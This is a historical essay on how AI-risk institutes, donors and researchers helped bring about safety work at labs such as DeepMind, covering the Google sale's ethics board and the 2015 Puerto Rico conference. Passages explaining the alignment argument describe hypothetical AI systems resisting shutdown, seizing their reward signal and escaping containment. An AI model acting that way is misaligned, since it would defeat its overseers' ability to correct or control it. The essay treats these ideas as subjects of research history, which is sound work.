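# How AI-risk organisations and their funders helped create safety teams at AI labs

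## The groups that worried about AI risk, and the labs, before 2015

Between 2010 and 2022, a small network of research institutes, donors and individual researchers feared that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and tried to get the companies building it to research how to prevent one. Three companies matter most. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. All three came to employ people who mainly do AI safety research, and the network supplied some of the earliest of these people and some of the money. It is harder to say how much of the research would exist without the network, since a company that sells AI systems has its own reasons to want them to behave as intended.

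The network (the AI risk community, for short) was tiny when the story begins.

### The institutes and their donors

The oldest AI-risk organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist with no university post, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years its staff mostly wrote for the public and, from 2006 to 2012, ran a ticketed conference called the Singularity Summit. By 2013 they had sold the conference, and that year they changed the institute's name and turned to mathematical research. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports only one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015.

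MIRI's money came from a few rich individuals and from readers of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Its *2013 in Review* (2014) lists donations totalling about $1.66 million for the twelve months from March 2013. Three men gave just over half of that: the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb ($525,000), the technology investor Peter Thiel ($250,000) and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype ($100,000). Grant-making bodies gave nothing, though MIRI had only begun applying to them in late 2013. When MIRI asked its larger donors how they had first heard of it, 21 of the roughly 35 who answered named Yudkowsky's posts on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

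One of those blogs, Overcoming Bias, began at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's prospects, including extinction. James Martin, a technology author turned philanthropist, gave the university more than £70 million that year, and according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* a small portion of the gift paid for Bostrom's institute. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history whose author warns that it is not unbiased, puts Martin's funding at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, less than £200,000 a year. In the early years this paid for three researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement and whatever else academic funders would pay for. FHI started the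 group blog in 2006, and LessWrong grew out of it, which helped to gather the readers who later paid for mathematical research in Berkeley. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers, took shape in the same city around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Ord, who worked at FHI, had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so donors who choose carelessly can lose nearly all the good their gift could have done. Applied to the risk of human extinction, the same reasoning made AI an attractive cause, because the possible loss was enormous and hardly anyone was working on it. By 2014 the movement was supplying some of the community's people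 and much of its way of arguing, but not yet the large sums. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, first made AI risk a priority in March 2015.

Two younger groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University (2012) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2014), also worried about AI risk. But MIRI and FHI still did almost all the work on it in 2014, with an estimated $1.75 million between them, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

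These people knew one another well, so what they later said about each other's influence is weaker evidence than the same words from an outsider. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that one of its staff had worked at FHI, that MIRI's former executive director had joined it as an analyst, and that his successor at MIRI shared a house with two of its other analysts.

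### A badly specified goal

Their shared worry started from the way many kinds of AI system are built. Engineers write down a measure of success and let the system search for whatever scores highest on it. The system pursues that measure, which only approximates what the engineers want. A program told to reduce the number of customer complaints, for example, may find that the easiest method is to make complaining difficult.

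When a system is weak, somebody notices the problem and fixes the measure. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were thinking about systems more capable than the people supervising them, and they used two claims to argue that the problem could then become catastrophic. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so there is no reason to expect a very clever machine to be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. Together, the two claims imply that a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and to take things that people need, even without any ill will towards them. Alignment research aims to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend.

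Programmers see the first part of this constantly. Nobody in 2014 could test whether a machine could and would act that way on a large scale, because no such machine existed.

In 2009 Bostrom began writing a book about extinction risks in general, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller published in 2014. On 3 August of that year Musk, then best known for Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Bill Gates recommended it too. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, described him as having the standing of a sage among Silicon Valley's elite. In his 2015 blog posts on machine intelligence, Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he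 had seen on the subject and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Bostrom's book undoubtedly reached these men, but it is less clear how much it changed their minds. It was certainly not the only way the idea spread. Thiel and Tallinn were giving money to MIRI before the book appeared. Altman thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI, and Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. So by early 2015 Altman was already talking to people in the community as well as reading their work. The best testimony to the book's influence comes from MIRI, which had every reason to claim credit for the year's surge of public attention but gave most of it to Bostrom, Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the new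 institutes.

### Why most AI researchers stayed away

The people who built AI systems were much harder to convince than the people who invested in them. Many thought the danger was implausible or absurdly remote. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Khatchadourian quotes another leading researcher who compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Robots at the time could barely open doors. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, thought the whole discussion was religion expressed in technical language.

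Even researchers who half-believed the argument would also have had professional reasons for caution. The debate took place on blogs and in newspapers rather than in the journals and conferences on which academic careers depend. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science to be done, and FHI's researchers responded by starting to submit papers to AI conferences. MIRI's research was remote from what most of the field was doing. It concerned questions in logic and decision theory, such as how a system should reason about computations like its own, while the field was excited about deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from large amounts of data. Open Philanthropy, explaining a $500,000 grant it made to MIRI in 2016, described the institute's communication as often idiosyncratic and undiplomatic. Open Philanthropy's staff believed this had made some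 mainstream researchers reluctant to engage with the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI.

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was among the exceptions. He gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013. But someone finishing a machine learning doctorate in 2014 who wanted to work on safety would have found almost no jobs outside two small institutes, neither of which did much machine learning.

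### Why the community looked to the labs

In 2014 it was not obvious that safety research belonged inside companies. MIRI planned to solve the basic theory first, without tying it to any particular system. Altman argued in his posts that the research needed to make superhuman machines safe was almost entirely separate from the work then being done to make AI useful. He wanted governments to require safeguards and to fund groups doing safety research.

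The contrary view gained ground over the next two years. In its 2016 explanation of its grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy said that it and its technical advisers had the intuition that safety research goes best when it is closely tied to research on the most advanced systems. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within twenty years. If that was the likely route, the place to study safety was where deep learning was moving fastest, which was increasingly a handful of corporate labs. These labs were hiring the leading researchers, could pay for far more computing than a university department, and had the newest systems to experiment on. They would also decide whether to use any safety methods that researchers invented.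 Open Philanthropy counted it in favour of the grant that MIRI was generally not drawing researchers away from top labs, where it guessed they would do more good.

This was a guess and was presented as one, with the caveat that it remained to be seen what safety work the labs would produce. One drawback is that a safety researcher at a lab works for the organisation whose products the research may call into question, and can lose their job, computers and access all at once. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly because it wanted some people to stay outside the standard approaches and think about how those approaches could go wrong.

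### What counts as a safety team

A safety team is a group inside an AI lab whose main job is research on keeping AI systems from causing unintended harm. Ethics, policy and security groups can also make AI less harmful, but their main jobs are different. An ethics group asks whether a use of AI is fair or acceptable, such as whether a face-recognition product should exist at all. Policy staff deal with governments and write the rules for customers. A security group keeps out intruders and stops thieves from copying the lab's models. These roles overlap in practice, since a safety researcher may study how an attacker can trick a model. A board that oversees a lab is not a safety team, whatever its name.

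The definition also affects who gets the credit. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* covers projects whose staff described their own work as AI safety or were pointed out by others in the field. It leaves out mainstream computer science on verification and control because its relevance is hard to judge. This is a reasonable way to count, but "AI safety" was largely the community's own label, so the count will tend to favour people connected to that community and miss others, such as an engineer who spent 2014 making a control system fail gracefully.

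### Four levers

The community had four ways of getting such teams started: convening, grants, ownership or a board seat, and people.

Convening means bringing the leaders of labs together with people who worry about AI risk. FHI tried this early, when Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at its January 2011 conference on machine intelligence, where Bostrom's manuscript was also circulating. Meetings cost little and can change what a founder thinks is respectable, but they don't commit anyone to act, and a founder who later acts on the worry may have had it before attending.

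Grants can pay for research at a lab, or at a university that trains the lab's future staff. This is field-building, which aims mainly to give a subject more researchers, jobs and prestige rather than to produce a particular result. The donor can attach conditions, and there is a record of the sum. But a lab with wealthy backers may have little need for the money, in which case the grant mainly helps the donor form a relationship with the lab.

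Investors get access to a company's founders and sometimes a vote. An early investor's influence shrinks as larger investors join, and it normally ends when the company is sold, as when Google bought DeepMind from backers who included Thiel and Tallinn. A board seat gives more influence, because directors can question the chief executive and, as a last resort, dismiss him.

The remaining way to influence the labs is for researchers from the community to take jobs there. This influence is the easiest to trace, because one can look up where somebody worked before, but it is also easy to overrate. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* notes that by the end of 2016 several key researchers had moved from MIRI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI. Each move added a safety researcher to a lab and took one from an institute, so the number of people working on the problem stayed the same while spending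 rose, because companies pay much more. The moves may still have been very valuable. The same analysis allows that a researcher could conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, though nobody had measured this.

### What would have happened anyway

Claims about influence compare what happened with what would have happened without a certain grant, meeting or person. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so people have to infer it.

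In its account of its 2015 grant to FLI, Open Philanthropy considered carefully what would have happened without its money. Musk had funded a competition for AI safety research, with $6 million to award in the first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that more of the proposals could win. Its staff reasoned that the competition very probably would not have funded the additional projects otherwise, because Musk's contribution was capped and nobody else was contributing. They thought some of the projects were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere. The claim that the grant let the competition fund more projects is therefore strong, while the claim that the research would not have existed without it is much weaker. Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because it did not want to demoralise talented applicants in a new field by turning them down.

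The same two questions arise for a safety team, and the evidence is usually worse. Documents from before the event help most, such as a hiring plan that the lab drew up before it met the donor, or a contract that makes safety research a condition of the money. Timing also matters, as does comparison with similar labs that had no contact with the community. If those labs set up safety teams at about the same time, the community's part was probably small. Testimony is stronger evidence when it comes from a manager who made the decision and has nothing to gain by sharing the credit. The community may also have affected only the date or size of a team that the lab would have set up anyway. A lab that hired safety researchers in 2016 but would otherwise have hired them in 2018 gained two years of work, which could matter a lot or very little depending on what the researchers did.

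Much of what people have written about the AI-risk community's influence proves less than it seems to. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2024, the institute published a farewell noting that leading AI labs now work on topics that once had only a marginal place in a single philosophy department. This is true, but it would also be true if the labs had ignored FHI and taken up those topics once their own systems began to misbehave.

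## DeepMind's early investors and the safety board promised in the Google sale

DeepMind was the first major lab in which people from the AI risk community owned shares. Two of MIRI's donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, invested in the company, and Tallinn joined its board. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it promised the founders an ethics and safety board to oversee the use of their technology.

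DeepMind's founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer; Shane Legg, an AI researcher from New Zealand; and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since their youth. Hassabis met Legg at University College London, where Hassabis took a doctorate in neuroscience. The three wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Few investors in 2010 saw this as a business, and Hassabis later recalled them asking what the product was.

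### How the founders met Peter Thiel

In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco at MIRI's Singularity Summit, which Thiel funded. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo, the company's first public appearance. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), a magazine article that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, describes the lecture as a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, which finally came through Legg.

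Hassabis spoke to Thiel at a party in Thiel's home. According to Business Insider, retelling a New York Times report, Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are equal in value but have quite different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. At the exchange rates of the time, that matches Hodson's figure of £1.4 million, most of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

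Some accounts credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Alton writes more cautiously in the Spectator article *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky "played a role in introducing" the founders to their first funder. That is plausible, since his institute ran the event, but Hassabis had picked out Thiel long before the party and won the second meeting himself. The community's main contribution was a conference that brought Thiel, a rich believer in AGI, together with people who wanted to build it.

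Thiel seems to have invested in DeepMind to speed up AI, not out of fear of it. In a talk at the 2009 summit, he said he worried more that the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave humans behind, would take too long to arrive than that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. So few investors were willing to back AGI in 2010 that the summit may well have brought DeepMind its first money months or years earlier than it would otherwise have come. If so, the AI risk community's best-documented effect on DeepMind before 2014 was helping the company to exist, which doesn't show whether it made the company safer.

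### What Shane Legg already believed

Legg had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines since before DeepMind existed. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ends by arguing that such a machine would have nearly absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring about great prosperity. In June 2011, a few months after Thiel's investment, he answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI being developed at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He gave human-level AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

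One of DeepMind's co-founders, its chief scientist, already ranked AI first among the century's dangers and did not need a shareholder to warn him about it. His own concern is the main alternative to investor influence as an explanation for everything DeepMind later did about safety, including hiring safety researchers from about 2016.

This explanation is not entirely separate, though, because Legg belonged to the same community. He gave his answers on the blog whose readers were funding MIRI, and his connections got Hassabis to the summit. The community probably influenced DeepMind through Legg, but that influence came from years of reading and argument among a few people who took superintelligence seriously when hardly anyone else did, and it didn't require an investment agreement.

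### Tallinn's one per cent

Tallinn, unlike Thiel, invested because he was frightened of AI. He had sold his share of Skype in 2009 and was looking for something to do next when he read Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. He was most persuaded by the argument that an AI system good enough at designing AI systems could keep improving itself until nobody could turn it off, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was sceptical at first, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), but changed his mind in March 2009 after four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco's airport. MIRI then introduced him to many people in the field. He probably found DeepMind through these contacts, but Semafor does not name anyone who made the introduction.

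Jaan Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first funding round, although writers often describe him and Peter Thiel as funding the company from the start. In the forum thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his investment fund bought shares in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. That stake would have been worth about £4 million at the £400 million sale price that newspapers reported. His seat on the board was more useful than the stake. His biography for *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* lists him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind.

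He told Semafor that his strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". The idea is that a promising lab will find investors anyway, so someone who worries about AI can take an indifferent investor's place in the round and object to the founders' plans.

If the round would have filled without Tallinn, his money did not speed up the lab, but it also replaced only one of several indifferent investors. Otherwise, his money helped pay for building the technology he feared. He was well aware of this second problem by the time he led the first large investment in Anthropic, which he feared might amount to "proliferation". The case for investing in DeepMind, where he held 1%, depends almost entirely on what he could do as a director.

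Tallinn came to doubt that companies were a good way to benefit the world. At Effective Altruism Global in 2018 he said that the organisations he supported were almost entirely non-profits, because anyone who optimises for both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. He also thought that the usual plan of AGI companies, to do fundamental research and then turn the results into a commercial advantage, almost never works. In his view, the groups that had advanced AI the furthest were in universities or in "cordoned off sections" of big companies with lots of cash. DeepMind inside Google fits the second description, though he did not name it.

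### The sale to Google

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. Hodson reports that DeepMind did not have to sell, because it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by making games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and its co-founder Larry Page had wanted to build AI since early in his career. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to stay in London and run as a separate entity.

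In an interview with Fortune, Hassabis discussed why he chose Google despite a higher offer from Meta, then called Facebook. Google and DeepMind announced the deal on 26 January 2014. Newspapers put the price at £400 million. Hodson puts it at $600 million and the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000%.

Neither Google nor DeepMind mentioned an ethics board at the time. The Information, a technology news site, reported it from a leak, and senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it. The fullest statement about its part in the deal comes from Tallinn, in The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). He said that, to the best of his knowledge, "Google's offer wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and that DeepMind chose Google partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee and advise the company.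 He also said he was not privy to the details of the negotiations.

Hassabis has since confirmed the part about money, so it is fairly safe to say that the founders turned down a higher bid. It is much less clear that they did so for the sake of the safety board, since they also got Google's computers, a London base and a sympathetic owner. Tallinn, who was the investor most worried about safety and had sat on the company's board, knew about this decision only at second hand.

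The push for the board seems to have come from inside DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind, says Suleyman was the most eager of the company's leaders to make Google agree to it. Mallaby's account fits Hodson's report, seven years earlier, that the founders led the negotiation. Tallinn, as a director, may have encouraged them over the preceding years, but neither he nor anyone else has claimed that he drafted the condition or insisted on it.

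The condition was strong on paper. Hodson describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up and which both companies signed in the year before the acquisition. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, so that Google could not simply take it. One of Hodson's sources thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another told him that all three founders sat on the panel.

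DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so the account relies on a few anonymous sources. If they were right, the contract dealt with who would control a machine that had not been built. Hodson describes no duty to employ safety researchers or fund safety research. The founders' presence on the board makes it look less neutral than the one Tallinn described.

### The board that nobody outside could see

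In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the board. He replied that DeepMind had convened it, that it was "progressing very well", that its purpose for now was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. By January 2017 The Guardian had asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had ever officially met, but Hassabis's reply was still the only answer on the record. A spokesperson now said that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and that bringing them up to speed took a long time.

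Bostrom defended the delay, telling the newspaper that a committee dealing with long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly. He said he could not think of another small group that had got its buyer to accept such a mechanism. This was reasonable in 2017, when AGI looked distant. But a board can't work well without members and meetings, and by later accounts this one met once, informally, in 2015 and then lapsed. If so, Hassabis's description in early 2016 was generous. The reserved power over AGI could still have existed on paper, since nobody would have needed to use it yet.

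DeepMind ran a second experiment in oversight at the same time, and in public. Suleyman led a division that built software for British hospitals, and he set up an independent panel to review it, which first met in June 2016. Its members took no pay and could speak freely. They included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Even so, one member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because, according to people familiar with the matter, he feared that the panel was window-dressing. When he had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, Suleyman had scoffed. (DeepMind told Hodson it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that the freedom to speak made it more radical than Bracken allowed.)

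In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. The review panel could criticise the move but had no say in it. This is the closest thing to a test of how DeepMind's oversight bodies worked when Google wanted something, although health software was far from AGI and the panel never had the legal powers that Hodson's sources attributed to the Ethics Board.

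### Trying to leave Google

The founders' later behaviour is better evidence of how effective the 2014 terms were. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group. Executives refused because they considered AI too strategically important to let go. In 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away.

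According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent. Google never let DeepMind go, although he writes that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to agree.

People who were confident that a contract already protected their most dangerous technology would have had less reason to spend three years seeking independence from Google. Hassabis might also have wanted independence for its own sake, since Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of him is that he is too consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world. But several people familiar with the effort have said he thought only a lab detached from Google's profit motive could develop AI responsibly, which suggests he did not think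 the Ethics Board had given DeepMind that separation.

Since then DeepMind has moved closer to its owner. Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three engineers told Fortune, for *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), that the change took away some of the lab's remaining independence, and one called it a small step in a gradual trend.

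Military work makes a sharper comparison because Tallinn had named it. In 2017 he gave an arms race in autonomous weapons as an example of why he did not want powerful AI to go to the highest bidder. Google dropped its published rule against AI for weapons in 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a researcher describes a long internal campaign against a deal without limits on killer robots or mass surveillance, which relied on petitions and private messages to executives. A working ethics board with power over DeepMind's technology would have been the obvious place to take the complaint.

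### What the investors could enforce

Once the sale closed, the investors had no votes left and nobody outside Google could enforce the promise. The remaining party to the agreement was DeepMind, which Google now owned, and a subsidiary can hardly sue its parent. The founders still had some leverage, but Hodson attributes it to the good publicity DeepMind brought and the loyalty of their researchers, who might otherwise have gone to Facebook or Apple. That seems right, since Google interfered little with the lab's research for several years and had strong commercial reasons to leave it alone.

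To make the promise last, an investor would have had to negotiate before the sale for a public list of the board's members, a schedule of meetings, and an outside body with the right to sue. Tallinn's 1% stake gave him no power to demand these terms. Musk, who invested about $8 million in DeepMind in 2013 and has said he did so to monitor the progress of AI, did not get them either. The founders could have held out for them, since Google wanted the founders more than the shares, but they apparently settled for less.

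In 2023, Tallinn said that "Plan A failed" after Anthropic and the other labs he had funded declined to sign a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. By then he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups. He complained that people at the labs were concerned in private but avoided public steps that would address the problem. Taking such steps is a harsher test of a lab than employing safety researchers, which DeepMind did by then. Hiring them cost Google little, and Legg had wanted safety research before Tallinn invested.

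## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

A year after Google bought his shares in DeepMind, Jaan Tallinn paid for "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought DeepMind's founders together with MIRI, FHI and some of the best-known professors in AI. This was the first conference of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had co-founded in 2014. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he had also co-founded, helped to organise it (CSER, 2015).

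FLI's president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In his book *Life 3.0*, as quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, he describes the conference's aim as moving the conversation "from worrying to working". He wanted people to stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on research that could start right away.

### The guests

People from the labs helped organise the conference as well as attend it. The eleven members of the scientific organising committee included all three of DeepMind's founders, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. DeepMind's leaders clearly already thought the subject was worth a meeting.

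About 80 people came. The biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman brought Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher who worked on the theory of general AI. At least seven more guests worked elsewhere in Google. Three were machine-learning or language researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, and the others worked on law, public policy, communications and social projects. Both founders of Vicarious, a small Californian AI company, attended. Nobody in the biographies worked for Facebook. Norvig and Horvitz are not listed either, so they seem to have helped organise the conference without attending.

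Six people came from FHI, including Bostrom, and five from MIRI, including Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy sent an analyst, Howie Lempel. Most of the prestigious guests came from universities. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Francesca Rossi was president of the field's leading international conference. Stuart Russell came, as did Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). Some guests were still students, such as Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford.

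FLI kept the press out and applied Chatham House Rules, which it took to mean that nobody would share a guest's remarks without permission. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, notes that the organisers did not make the conference public until it was over. The official reason for the privacy was to allow candid discussion, but it also reassured researchers who feared being associated with MIRI. In San Juan a professor could question Yudkowsky for an hour over dinner without anybody reporting it, and could see the president of the AAAI doing the same.

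The programme helped too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Saturday began with overview talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, and ended with three hours on jobs. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed how and when people might build human-level AI. The organisers asked everyone to hold questions about whether machines would have goals until the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks in that session, and Legg and Yudkowsky were on the panel. Monday morning covered law and ethics, with Google's general counsel on the panel. Each full day also had more than two hours of free time and group discussion on the beach.

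So the guests spent a day and a half on subjects that any computer scientist could discuss without embarrassment before Bostrom spoke. This was a good design for a first meeting, but the audience was friendly, and public critics such as Oren Etzioni do not appear among the participants.

### The open letter and the research priorities

Within a week of the last session, FLI released an open letter with a longer paper attached, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). The Future of Humanity Institute reported shortly afterwards that Russell, Tegmark and its own Daniel Dewey had written the first drafts of both. Those who commented on the paper included Hassabis, Horvitz, Dileep George of Vicarious and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser.

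The paper starts with questions unrelated to superintelligence, such as which jobs machines will take over first and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. It then sets out four kinds of research that would make AI systems more dependable.

- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Engineers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. It is harder for systems that learn, and for robots whose designers only partly know the world the robot will work in.
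- **Validity** asks whether those were the right properties to want ("Did I build the right system?"). A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment meets assumptions φ, the behaviour meets requirements ψ". The proof can be sound and the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is a poor description of what people wanted.
- **Security** means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
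- **Control** means letting people step in after the system has started running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). The drafters suggested studying how an automated car hands over to its driver.

Their example of a validity failure comes from the textbook that Russell wrote with Norvig. A designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The designer should have asked for a clean floor.

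Russell, Tegmark and Dewey then applied the same four headings to machines that might one day outperform people at most mental tasks. Verification has to cover a system that rewrites itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it difficult for such a system to prove that an equally powerful successor reasons correctly. Validity requires getting a machine to learn human values that nobody can write down in full, and preventing it from seizing control of its own reward signal. Security includes building containers that a badly behaved system cannot escape. Control has to deal with a machine that resists being switched off.

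Bostrom and MIRI had made these arguments, and the priorities paper, which the president of the AAAI signed, cites their papers. Nate Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, wrote that MIRI had compiled its technical agenda in preparation for the conference and that the priorities paper cites it extensively.

### How the wording made the worry acceptable

The vacuum cleaner example shows that a machine can do exactly as it was told and still do the wrong thing. The long-term half of the paper applies this point to a more capable machine. The drafters answered the objection that such machines are centuries away by arguing that a non-negligible chance of success was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

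The insurance argument is sound, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or on what. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, but nobody had comparable figures for the risk from superintelligence. A sceptic could accept the whole argument and still conclude that a few doctoral students would be enough.

The drafters also presented their agenda as a continuation of earlier work in the field. In 2008 and 2009 an AAAI panel led by Horvitz and Selman had considered the long-term future of AI. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but they agreed that more research on preventing unexpected behaviour in complex systems would be valuable. The drafters quoted the panel, which let readers support the research without believing in an intelligence explosion.

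The letter itself, published by the Future of Life Institute (2015), is milder still. The signatories praise the potential of AI, mention eradicating disease and poverty, and recommend research to make systems "robust and beneficial" and avoid "potential pitfalls". They do not use the words "risk", "extinction" or "superintelligence". Even so, some people called the agenda "anti-AI", a description that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) vigorously rejected in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

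### Who signed from the labs

More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three DeepMind founders, both founders of Vicarious and about six other people from Google, among them Norvig. FLI's later list adds Geoffrey Hinton, who divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and senior researchers at Microsoft and IBM. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter (2015), and more than 11,000 eventually did.

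Etzioni also signed. He had publicly mocked the fear of superintelligence, but he had also argued, in a paper that Russell, Tegmark and Dewey cite, that society will reject autonomous systems unless engineers can make them safe. Signing was consistent with both opinions, so his signature, like LeCun's and Norvig's, shows only that he thought research on dependable AI was worthwhile.

People often confuse this letter with FLI's July 2015 letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Hassabis, LeCun, Horvitz, Norvig, Etzioni, Musk and Stephen Hawking signed both, so it is easy to mix up the two letters' signatory counts. According to Ariel Conn's year-end review for FLI, *2015* (2015), more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people signed the weapons letter. Signing it is not evidence of a person's views on superintelligence or on safety research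 inside a lab, because the letter concerned what armies should be allowed to use.

### Musk's $10 million

According to Conn, Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research at the end of the conference. FLI announced the pledge on 15 January, four days after the first signatures. In the announcement, reproduced in Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them.

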